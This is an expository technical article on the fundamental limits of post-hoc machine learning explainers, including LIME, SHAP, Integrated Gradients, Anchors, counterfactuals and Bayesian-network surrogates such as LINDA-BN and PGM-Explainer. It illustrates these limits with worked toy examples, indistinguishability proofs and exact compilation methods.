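# Fundamental limits on what post-hoc explainers can reveal about a machine learning model

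## What is a post-hoc explainer, and what is it meant to reveal?

A post-hoc explainer is a method that explains the outputs of a trained machine learning model without changing the model. The model is a function f. Its input x is a list of d features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and its output f(x) is a number, a probability or a class label such as "approve" or "refuse". Training adjusts f until it fits past examples, and often nobody can read the resulting function. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that network had 941 adjustable weights.

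A model is a black box when people can query it but cannot see or follow its internal workings. Explainers are for people who have to deal with such models, such as a doctor deciding whether to act on a predicted diagnosis, an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused, or a developer looking for errors. They want to know why the model gave a particular output, and usually also what it would do in other cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) make the second question central in *Anchors*, where they say that people who understand a model should be able to predict its behaviour on inputs they have not yet seen.

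Explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes f over all its inputs. One way to get it is to train a surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree, to imitate f everywhere. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) observed that rule-based global surrogates tend to be either too crude to match the black box or too large to read. A local explanation covers only the output at one input, and the best-known explainers are of this kind.

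### How the main methods work

We can compare post-hoc explainers on a small function. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1), where f equals 1.

The simplest local explanation is the gradient. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined the explanation of a two-class classifier at a point x₀ as ∇p(x₀), the vector of partial derivatives of the predicted probability p. Each entry is the rate at which p changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They approximated the class score S near an image I₀ by a linear function, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S at I₀, and ranked the pixels by the magnitude of their entries in w. For the toy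 function, extended to all real numbers, the gradient is (x₂, x₁), so both features score 1 at (1, 1).

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no derivatives, only queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it in four steps:

1. Rewrite the input as a list of on/off components that a person can grasp, such as the words present in a text.
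2. Switch off random components to make many variants z, and query the model for each f(z).
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to x, using πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear surrogate g with at most K components to the weighted variants.

In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

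where z′ is the on/off version of z and Ω is a penalty on complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They can be useful. One text classifier told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on fresh data, and LIME showed that it leaned on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. The surrogate need not be linear, either: decision trees, rules and Bayesian networks (graphs of variables linked by conditional probabilities) can fill the same place.

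SHAP comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players who share out the output among themselves. Write v(S) for the average output when the features in a set S keep their values from x and the others vary. The score of feature i is its Shapley value,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that leave out i. This is the average change in v when feature i joins, taken over all orders of revealing the features.

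For the toy function, the average output with nothing revealed is v(∅) = 0.25, because both coins come up 1 in a quarter of cases. Revealing either feature as 1 raises the average to 0.5, and revealing both raises it to 1. There are two orders:

| Order | Change due to x₁ | Change due to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
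| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Each feature gets 0.375, and 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1, the output. Scores that add up this way have additive completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and meet two other conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

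"The others vary" can mean that the remaining features vary as they do among inputs that share the revealed values, or that they vary independently of those values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions of v agree only when the features are independent, as the coins are. Otherwise, one model and one input can have two different sets of SHAP scores, each correct under its own definition of v.

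Integrated Gradients answers a weakness of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the curve is flat and the gradient is 0, as if x did not matter. Their remedy is to pick a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

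IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, x now gets a score of 1. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), so they depend heavily on the baseline. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), each feature gets 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0) but 0.375 with (0.5, 0.5). The axioms also don't determine which method to prefer. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to x₁, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

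Anchors explain a prediction with a rule instead of scores. In the 2018 paper, an anchor is a set of conditions A that the input x satisfies and that nearly fixes the label. Its precision is the probability that f(z) = f(x) for a random input z satisfying A, and its coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies A. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, estimating precision by sampling, until precision reaches a threshold (0.95 in the paper's experiments). For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the words "not" and "bad". In the coin example, "x₁ = 1" has precision 0.5 and coverage 0.5. Adding "x₂ = 1" raises precision to 1 and reduces coverage to 0.25.

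Counterfactual explanations point to a different input with a different outcome: with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, the applicant would have got the loan. Wachter and colleagues find the new input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. Raising λ forces the output towards y′, and the second term keeps x′ near x. They suggest a distance that sums the change in each feature divided by that feature's typical spread, which favours changes to few features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call a counterfactual strong if no closer input has a different label, and weak if it merely has one. Heuristic searches guarantee only the weak kind. At (1, 1) the toy function has two strong counterfactuals, (0, 1) and (1, 0).

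A counterfactual shows that a model's output depends on the attributes it changes, but not whether the output also depends on the others. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for the black students in the sample changed their race as well as their test score, which showed that the network's output depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students changed only the score, although the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that an unchanged attribute is irrelevant.

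### The assumption of local simplicity

These methods rest on the hope that a model too complicated to describe as a whole can be described near one input. The *Anchors* paper describes "zooming in" on individual predictions. Pedreschi and colleagues stated explicitly in 2018 that the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, may be arbitrarily complex over the whole dataset, but that near each data point there is "a high chance that the decision boundary is clear and simple".

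They argue that a model with a tangled boundary around every training point has probably overfitted, meaning that it has memorised its examples and will do badly on new ones. They assume a high-quality model that has not overfitted, so such tangles should be rare. This argument has some force, but it concerns what is likely across a dataset, while the person receiving an explanation has only one point. They also don't specify how large the neighbourhood is. Any differentiable function looks linear in a small enough neighbourhood, but how small depends on the function the explainer was supposed to clarify. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in both their papers that a model may be highly non-linear even close to the input. Günther and colleagues have since proved that, for several standard methods, an explanation can narrow down the model's behaviour elsewhere only if the recipient already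 knows that the model is simple in some such way.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

The toy function shows how the choice of neighbourhood changes LIME's coefficients. Suppose LIME gives all four on/off patterns of the two features an equal chance, "off" means 0, and D is ordinary straight-line distance. For a kernel of width σ, the exact best linear fit then gives each feature the coefficient 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). This is close to 0.5 for a very wide kernel and about 0.73 for σ = 1, and it approaches 1, the value of the gradient, as the kernel narrows.

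With more complicated functions, the sign of a coefficient can change too. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points, and explained one input with linear classifiers fitted inside circles of different sizes. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Surrogates fitted in smaller circles also matched the network better, but covered less of it.

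Wachter and colleagues illustrated the practical consequence with a score curve in a single variable. Straight-line approximations around the same point sloped up or down depending on the range they covered. For someone who wants a score of −10 or lower, the line that is exact at the point predicts −10 at an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two other lines are flat and never reach −10, and a fourth predicts −10 near 0.9, which is a local peak. A counterfactual search finds a suitable input at 2.15. The comparison favors the counterfactual a little unfairly, as Wachter and colleagues admit, since it would not help someone who wanted the local slope.

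A surrogate meant to be local can also fail to reflect the model's behaviour near the input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that the LIME software, run on tabular data, drew its samples from the whole dataset and relied on the weights alone to make the fit local. On the half-moons dataset, its surrogates for three scattered inputs had similar slopes and followed the overall boundary instead of the nearby part. When they instead sampled around the boundary point closest to the input, average agreement with the model near the input rose from 0.67 to 0.85 on a credit dataset (1 would be perfect). Tuning LIME's kernel width had raised it only to 0.70.

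But better sampling does not remove the choice. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that LIME, the regression version of SHAP, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and four other methods all fit a linear function to f, and differ only in the neighbourhood and measure of error they use. It also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a surrogate fits f on one neighbourhood, there is another on which its largest error is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the class G can achieve over all inputs. That other neighbourhood may be far from the input being explained, so the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It still rules out an explanation that is best for all purposes, unless f itself belongs to G, in which case d(f, G) is zero.

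### Faults of an algorithm and limits of explanation

Some of these problems come from a particular algorithm or its settings, and more samples or better settings can fix them. LIME, for example, samples at random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined the sources of this uncertainty, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists instability and hard-to-tune kernel widths among LIME's weaknesses. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derived LIME's exact coefficients for linear models. They are proportional to the gradient, as one would want, but badly chosen parameters can make LIME miss important features.

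A limit is a failure that remains even when the explanation is computed exactly. For example, a second function, g(x₁, x₂) = 0.75·x₁ + 0.75·x₂ − 0.5, takes the same two coins as inputs. At (1, 1) its output is 1, its average output is 0.25 and its SHAP scores are 0.375 and 0.375, just as for x₁·x₂. But at (1, 0), x₁·x₂ is 0 and g is 0.25, because the effect of each feature depends on the other in x₁·x₂ but not in g. The scores have no sampling error, so more computing power would not help someone tell the two functions apart from the prediction and its scores.

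*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives an example with more features, again with exact values and independent inputs. The model uses a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ when X₆ is negative or zero and a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ when X₆ is positive. For an input with x₆ below zero, X₃ does not affect the output, yet its SHAP score is generally not zero. This is because x₃ comes before x₆ in half of all feature orders, and at that stage the average still includes inputs where X₆ is positive. Amoukou and Brunel count this as a violation of what a local score should do. The result can also be read as a comparison between the input and the average case, where X₃ does matter. On that reading, the mistake is to treat the score as a description of the formula in force at x. Under either interpretation, even an exact SHAP score does not show which features that formula uses.

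Günther and colleagues generally take the same position. They assume the recipient gets the true SHAP values and attribute the failures to the setup, in which a small local report describes an arbitrarily complex function, rather than to "bad" algorithms.

The limits can concern a model's behaviour at other inputs, as the two coin functions illustrate, or the reasoning inside the model. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on every input receive equal scores, so that accidents of training do not affect the scores. Scores that meet this requirement cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways.

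Keeping an explanation short can also make it less faithful. LIME caps the number of words it shows so that people can read the result, but Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. An applicant with one decision and one explanation also has no access to f to check them against, and the bank that supplies both may prefer an explanation that looks harmless. Günther and colleagues cite several published ways for a dishonest provider to manipulate local explanations.

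## What does a Bayesian network fitted around one prediction miss?

A list of feature scores cannot show how features work together. Between 2020 and 2023 several researchers tried to solve this by using a Bayesian network as the surrogate. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct dependence, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table with the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The product of these tables gives the joint probability of all the variables:

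Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π Pr(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

For example, suppose smoking causes lung disease and stained fingers, and both lung disease and colds cause coughing. A network with these four arrows needs only 10 probabilities, whereas a full table covering every combination of the five yes/no variables needs 31.

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know their values, the remaining variables add no information about it. The blanket of lung disease contains smoking, coughing and colds. Colds belong in it because a cold makes lung disease less likely in a patient who coughs. Stained fingers are outside the blanket because they add no information once the doctor knows whether the patient smokes. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) traces the term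 to Judea Pearl's 1988 work. It also notes that this way of finding the blanket assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies.

A Bayesian network can show things that SHAP scores leave out. For the coin function x₁·x₂, the network has an arrow from each coin to the output and a table with one row for each combination of coin values. The table shows that x₂ makes no difference when x₁ is 0, which distinguishes the function from the linear one with the same SHAP scores.

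### How LINDA-BN works

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020) built an explainer of this kind, LINDA-BN, in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*. It takes an input x, with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the label c that the model gives it. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw each feature uniformly from the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε], where ε is 0.1 by default. Repeat this to make 300 samples, and query the model for the label of each.
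2. Cut each continuous feature into four bins at its quartiles.
3. Learn a graph over the features and the label by hill climbing, which repeatedly makes the small change to the graph that most improves a score.
4. Compute the probability of each label in the learned network.
5. Return the whole network if it has at most 10 nodes, and otherwise only the Markov blanket of the label.

The score, known as BIC, is the log-likelihood of the samples minus (log n)/2 for each parameter in the tables, where n is the number of samples. An extra arrow therefore improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than the penalty for the parameters it adds. Hill climbing can stop before reaching the highest-scoring graph, but finding that graph is computationally intractable in general.

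Moreira and colleagues then judge the prediction by four rules:

- Rule 1, high confidence: arrows run from features into the label, and Pr(Class = c) is close to 1.
- Rule 2, unreliable prediction: the label is independent of every feature. They regard such a prediction as incorrect.
- Rule 3, contrast effect: the network favours a different label from the model's.
- Rule 4, uncertainty: the network favours c, but with a probability well below 1.

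The rules give no numerical cut-off between "close to 1" and "well below 1". The probability they use is roughly the share of the 300 samples that received label c, which anyone could count without learning a graph.

### Does "high confidence" mean that a prediction is right?

Moreira and colleagues tested the rules on two neural networks, one that predicted diabetes with 73.8% accuracy and one that classified breast tumours with 98.4% accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the verdicts on the diabetes test set were:

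| Verdict | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 76% | 96% | 57% | 86% |
| Unreliable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Contrast effect | 18% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 4% | 29% | 14% |

The explainer gave most of the errors its "high confidence" verdict, and Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that it gave little insight into why the model made them. A patient already knows which label the model predicted, so the useful comparison is between right and wrong predictions of the same label. For positive predictions, "high confidence" was about 1.3 times as common when the model was right (76% against 57%). For negative predictions, it was only 1.1 times as common (96% against 86%). These ratios are rough. All the percentages for errors are close to multiples of one seventh, so they may come from very few patients.

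The paper concludes that contrast effects and uncertainty occur mostly among misclassified points. The diabetes test set supports this for uncertainty but not for contrast effects, which were more frequent among true positives than among false positives or false negatives. The rules did best on the breast cancer training set, where 67% of false negatives showed a contrast effect and another 17% showed uncertainty, while 88% of true negatives received "high confidence". But every false positive in both the training and test sets for breast cancer also received "high confidence".

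The verdicts also depend heavily on ε. With a very small ε, 92% of the diabetes points were labeled "high confidence". When ε reached half the feature range, almost 80% were labeled "uncertainty", although the model and its predictions were the same. On the breast cancer data, a larger ε mostly produced more contrast effects. Moreira and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 after seeing these results, because they wanted confident explanations that could still flag errors.

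A simple case shows why ε matters so much. Suppose the label changes at a threshold in one feature, and the input lies at a distance m from the threshold. If ε is larger than m, the expected share of samples that keep the original label is

1/2 + m/(2ε).

For m = 0.08, every sample keeps the label at ε = 0.05, but the share falls to 0.9 at ε = 0.1 and 0.58 at ε = 0.5. The same prediction can therefore appear certain or close to a coin flip, depending on ε. The share depends only on m and ε, so it measures the distance to the decision boundary relative to the size of the neighbourhood and doesn't take the patient's true condition into account. A model that has learned something false about a whole group of patients can put them far from its boundary, and LINDA-BN will then report high confidence in the wrong predictions.

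If the decision boundary is flat and the samples spread evenly around x, at least half of them should fall on the same side as x. A contrast effect therefore requires a boundary that bends around x, unless it comes from sampling noise. Such a boundary may be a reason for caution, but a correct model can also have one.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that users of local surrogates state the neighbourhood, report how well the surrogate fits, and check whether the result is stable across random seeds and baselines. For LINDA-BN, this would mean at least reporting ε next to the verdict and repeating the analysis for a few other values of ε.

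### What the arrows can and cannot show

A label that never changes within the neighbourhood is independent of every feature there. Adding an arrow into it can't improve the fit, and BIC penalises each arrow, so a correct search leaves the label unconnected. Rule 2 then classes the prediction as "incorrect", even though the constant label only means that the boundary is far away. In the experiments, rule 2 never applied at ε = 0.1, and on the diabetes data it applied only above 0.2. The search apparently added arrows to the label even at points where rule 2 should have applied.

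In one of the paper's examples, a correctly classified tumour described by 30 features, the Markov blanket contained six features with arrows into the label. Moreira and colleagues report full confidence in the diagnosis across the perturbed samples. If all 300 samples had the same label, they contained no evidence that any of the six features mattered. Even if the labels varied somewhat, 300 samples are few for such a graph. Six features with four bins each can combine in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways, so at least 3,796 rows of the label's probability table would have no sample.

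One remedy is to look for the boundary deliberately. *ABLE* (2025) generates pairs of points on either side of the boundary near the input and fits a linear classifier to them instead of to random samples. The surrogate is then fitted to predictions that vary, but it again has only one coefficient per feature.

Arrows between features are even easier to misread, because LINDA-BN samples each feature separately, which removes any correlation the features have in the real data. *An optimized Belief-Rule-Based (BRB) approach* (Nimmy, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) recommends LINDA-BN over LIME for gene-expression data because genes are interconnected. But the samples don't reflect how genes vary together in patients, so an arrow between two genes can come only from chance or from how the model combines them to set the label. Sampling features separately can also produce combinations of values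 that no patient has, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* notes that local surrogates are most reliable when the perturbed inputs stay near the data.

The direction of an arrow can also be arbitrary. If only one feature is related to the label, an arrow from the feature to the label fits exactly as well as the reverse. Yet Moreira and colleagues associate arrows into the label with a clear prediction, and arrows out of it with a point near the boundary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, a method should return all of them instead of an arbitrary one. For a Bayesian network, this would mean leaving such arrows undirected.

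Moreira and colleagues warn that people tend to read these graphs as cause and effect, although the arrows don't imply it. However, because the explainer sets the feature values itself, a reliable link between a feature and the label does show that changing the input changes the model's output, though not that changing the patient's blood sugar would change the disease.

Later work has not always distinguished these. *LaPLACE* (2023), another explainer that returns a Markov blanket, presents the blanket as a causal graph. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) applies Markov blankets to recourse, the changes a person can make to obtain a different decision. It explicitly assumes that each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known, that faithfulness holds, and that an ideal model would use the features in the blanket.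 Queries around one input cannot establish that the first two assumptions hold for real people.

### PGM-Explainer and graph neural networks

Some models take a graph as input, such as a set of accounts linked by ratings. In a graph neural network, each layer combines each node's features with messages from its neighbours. With three layers, a prediction about one account can depend on accounts up to three links away.

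Vu and Thai (2020) designed *PGM-Explainer* for such models. It repeatedly picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and queries the model. To explain a prediction about one node, it records whether each nearby node was altered and whether the model's prediction for that nearby node changed significantly. It then tests pairs of variables for independence, discards variables that seem irrelevant, and learns a Bayesian network over the rest by hill climbing on the BIC score. Users can forbid arrows out of the target prediction, which removes some of the ambiguity about the arrows' direction.

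The fitted network is more informative than a ranking. In one example, the model assigned a role to node E in a small pattern of five nodes. In the explanation, the probability of that role was 47.2% when nothing was known about E's neighbours and 65.8% once the state of A was known. A reader can also see how the probability changes with A and B together, which additive scores cannot show.

Vu and Thai proved that the variables kept by their tests include the whole Markov blanket of the target, provided that a perfect map exists. A perfect map is a Bayesian network with exactly the same independences as the sampled data. This assumption fails if, for example, the explainer alters each node with probability 1/2, and the prediction for the whole graph changes exactly when it alters one of two particular nodes but not both. The prediction is then independent of each node alone, although the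 two together determine it, so tests on pairs of variables would discard both nodes. The example is narrow, because any probability other than 1/2 would restore some dependence, but a weak dependence needs many samples to detect.

In the experiments, PGM-Explainer had its largest advantage where features interact. On a synthetic dataset designed so that no single neighbour determines a node's role, it identified the relevant nodes with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for a version of SHAP and 61.2% for GNNExplainer, an earlier method for the same kind of model. On a simpler dataset, PGM-Explainer scored 96.5% and SHAP 94.7%. These scores treat all the nodes in the target's pattern as the correct explanation, but Vu and Thai observed that the model could sometimes determine a role without using all of them.

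The tests on real data have a similar weakness. On a Bitcoin trading network, 87% of the top three accounts named by PGM-Explainer counted as correct, compared with 54% for SHAP. An account counted as wrong if it hadn't rated the target or had rated it negatively. This rule is a sensible guess at which accounts a trust model should use, but nobody knew which ones this model used. A third test also measured how plausible the explanations looked. Ten people scored explanations for 48 images of handwritten digits by how important the highlighted regions seemed, and they preferred PGM-Explainer's.

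### Two models that give the same answers

Vu and Thai later studied what methods like their own cannot reveal about graph neural networks that process data over time, such as traffic speeds on a road network. They published this work in 2022 as *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, and a revised version in 2023 as *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*.

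Each proof constructs two models that work differently inside but respond identically to every query of a given type. An explainer that relies on those queries gets the same data from both models, so it must return the same explanation for both, which is wrong for at least one of them. The queries cause this failure, not the simplicity of the explanation, because the proofs allow the explainer to return any dynamic Bayesian network (an extension of Bayesian networks to variables that change over time).

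The simplest construction has four nodes in a square, numbered 1 to 4 in order. The model must output, at node 1, the largest positive value that has appeared so far at node 3. Nodes 1 and 3 are at opposite corners, so the value must travel through node 2 or node 4. One model uses node 2 and silences node 4, while its twin does the reverse. A silenced node subtracts a constant K from its signal and sends the result only if it is positive, so it sends nothing when the signal is at most K.

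An explainer that changes only node values, and keeps them at or below K, cannot identify which route the model uses, however many samples it takes. K is a property of the trained model and can be arbitrarily large, and explainers usually give little weight to large perturbations. The theorem also holds for graph neural networks without a time dimension, and Vu and Thai list PGM-Explainer among the methods it concerns.

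The route matters if the graph changes. If someone removes the link between nodes 2 and 3, the model that uses node 2 outputs zero, while the other model's output stays the same. An explainer that removes links would reveal this difference.

However, removing links can also fail to distinguish two different models. In a line of three nodes, for example, one model might output at node 1 the larger of the values at nodes 2 and 3, while another outputs the value at node 2. If node 2 has the value 5 and node 3 has the value 3, both models output 5. Removing the link between nodes 2 and 3 leaves both outputs at 5, and removing the link between nodes 1 and 2 reduces both to zero. Only a change in the values, such as raising node 3 to 7, distinguishes the models. Vu and Thai include node 3 in the explanation because the first model compares its value with node 2's, though one could object that node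 3 did not affect the output at the original input and need not appear in a local explanation.

Both kinds of query together are still not enough for a model with memory. In Vu and Thai's third construction, one model stores the largest past value at node 1, where it gives its answer, and the other stores it at node 3, where the value arrives. The two models give the same answers for all values up to K, whichever links are removed, because removing a link cuts it at every time step. Vu and Thai suggest cutting a link at only some of the steps. If the link is cut after a large value has arrived, the model with its memory at node 1 can still output that value, but the other cannot.

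Vu and Thai's experiments confirm that the choice of query matters. On a six-node ring where the correct path was known, GNNExplainer with changes to node values found all the correct links but also returned half of the incorrect ones. A simple method that removed links and ranked them by their effect on the output made no mistakes. For traffic data from Shenzhen and Los Angeles, Vu and Thai also built pairs of models that had identical outputs but stored past information differently. Because they assembled these pairs from separately trained layers to make the outputs match, the experiment shows that such pairs can exist with trained components, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

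Later explainers for these models go beyond simple perturbation. *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* introduces TemGX, which searches for the parts of a changing graph responsible for an output and accounts for how influence fades with time. In *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) trace how information moves through the model itself. This tracing could in principle distinguish the two routes around the square, but it requires access to the model's internals.

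## What is lost when the model being explained is itself a Bayesian network?

A Bayesian network is a good test case for explainers because we can compute its reasoning exactly and compare the explanation with it. It can also make predictions when only some of the features are known, which most other models cannot do.

*Beyond Shapley* (2026) notes that the exact computation is #P-hard for Bayesian networks in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. But it is fast for polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two nodes. A three-node polytree is enough to show what feature scores leave out.

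### Two models with the same scores

Suppose diseases A and B are independent and each affects 10% of patients, and a symptom E occurs if a patient has either disease. The network has arrows from A and B to E, and the model predicts A from E and B.

P(A) is 0.1 before any features are known. The symptom E occurs in 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of patients, so learning E raises P(A) to 0.1/0.19 = 0.526. Learning that the patient also has B returns P(A) to 0.1, because B accounts for the symptom. Learning B alone leaves P(A) at 0.1.

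The Shapley values are simplest in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) uses this scale for naive Bayes, a network in which each feature's only parent is the class. The classifier multiplies the prior odds of the class by one likelihood ratio per feature, so the features' effects add up in log-odds.

We can build a naive Bayes classifier that also starts from P(A) = 0.1, with likelihood ratios of √10 for E and 1/√10 for B. The two models then predict:

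| Known features | P(A), two-cause network | P(A), naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.526 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.034 |
| E and B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the two-cause network, E adds ln 10 to the log-odds if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after. Its Shapley value is therefore half of ln 10, or +ln√10. B subtracts ln 10 if it comes after E and changes nothing if it comes before, so its value is −ln√10. In the naive Bayes classifier, E always adds ln√10 and B always subtracts it. Both models give the patient with E and B the same prediction and the same Shapley values.

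The scores cannot show that, in the two-cause network, B matters only once E is known. With two features, the scores sum to the total change in the output, and their difference is v({E}) − v({B}), where v(S) is the log-odds given the features in S. The sum is 0 and the difference is ln 10 in both models, so both get the same scores even though v({E}) and v({B}) each differ between the models.

The models also disagree on complete inputs, so the difference can matter even to a doctor who always knows both features. If a patient has E but not B, the two-cause network gives A a probability of 1, since nothing else could have caused the symptom. The naive Bayes classifier gives A a probability of only 0.32 if, for example, its parameters are set so that B occurs in 10% of patients with A and 31.6% of those without.

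The problem also arises when the scores are computed on the probability scale instead of in log-odds. On the probability scale, the two-cause network has scores of +0.213 and −0.213, while this naive Bayes classifier has scores of +0.113 and −0.113. But another naive Bayes classifier, with ratios of about 7.12 and 1/7.12, has the same scores as the two-cause network.

Naive Bayes is the only case in which the scores lose very little. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that with two classes, the Shapley values differ from the model's own log-odds contributions only by a shift that is the same for every person. A recipient who doesn't know what kind of model is being explained therefore can't tell whether a pair of scores describes its arithmetic almost completely or leaves out the main point.

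Some researchers would object to giving B a score at all, since B alone carries no information about A. They call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises popular attribution methods for assigning importance to suppressors, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines a feature as important if it is statistically associated with the target. By that definition B should score zero. However, a model that ignored B would give our patient a 52.6% chance of having A instead of 10%. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that looking at features one at a time is not enough. A single score for B cannot show that B is uninformative alone but decisive when combined with E.

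### Exact explanations by compilation

Logic can be used to explain a Bayesian network without scores. A network that classifies discrete features using a probability threshold is a yes/no function. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) compile this function into an ordered decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that checks one feature at each node and ends in "yes" or "no". The diagram gives the same answer as the network on every input.

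They then read two kinds of explanation from the diagram. Their example is a naive Bayes classifier that admits a student if the probability of admission is at least 0.5. One first-time applicant has work experience, good grades and a pass in the entrance exam.

- A minimum-cardinality explanation is the smallest set of positive features that would still secure the decision if the student's other positive features became negative. Here it is work experience and good grades.
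- A prime-implicant explanation is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the others take, and from which no feature can be dropped. This student has three: work experience and good grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and good grades.

A prime-implicant explanation resembles an anchor with a precision of exactly 1, and the guarantee covers all inputs, not just a sample.

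This method distinguishes our two models. At a threshold of 0.5, the two-cause network compiles to "yes if E is present and B is absent". (B cannot occur without E, because A would have caused E too, but the compiled function counts that combination as "no".) The naive Bayes classifier with the rates given above compiles to "no" for everyone. For the patient with both features, the prime-implicant explanation in the two-cause network is "B is present". In naive Bayes it is the empty set, because no feature is needed to guarantee the "no".

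Compilation loses the probability. The set "work experience, first application and exam" explains the admission of both the student above, to whom the model gives a probability of 0.997, and a similar student with poor grades, to whom it gives only 0.564.

A single classification can also have many exact explanations. Shih and colleagues took a naive Bayes classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes with 91% accuracy and compiled it into a diagram of 630 nodes. One Republican's classification had 30 prime-implicant explanations, and the shortest two listed nine votes each. The minimum-cardinality explanations for the same congressman listed only three yes-votes, because they leave his no-votes as they are.

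Compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) made compilation considerably faster and extended it to more than two classes. Their algorithm arranges the features in a tree based on the network's independences. It fixes the features a few at a time and stops as soon as it detects that the remaining ones won't change the answer.

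On 554 problems with 13 to 30 features and a limit of four hours each, the newer algorithm finished 492 and the earlier one finished 166. It reduced the time for one problem from 24,374 seconds to 30, though another still took 1,936 seconds. The resulting circuit can be compact, as with one classifier whose 4,194,304 possible inputs were all covered by a circuit of 2,453 nodes. But the worst-case time still grows exponentially, and the test problems all had only two classes because the earlier algorithm could not handle more.

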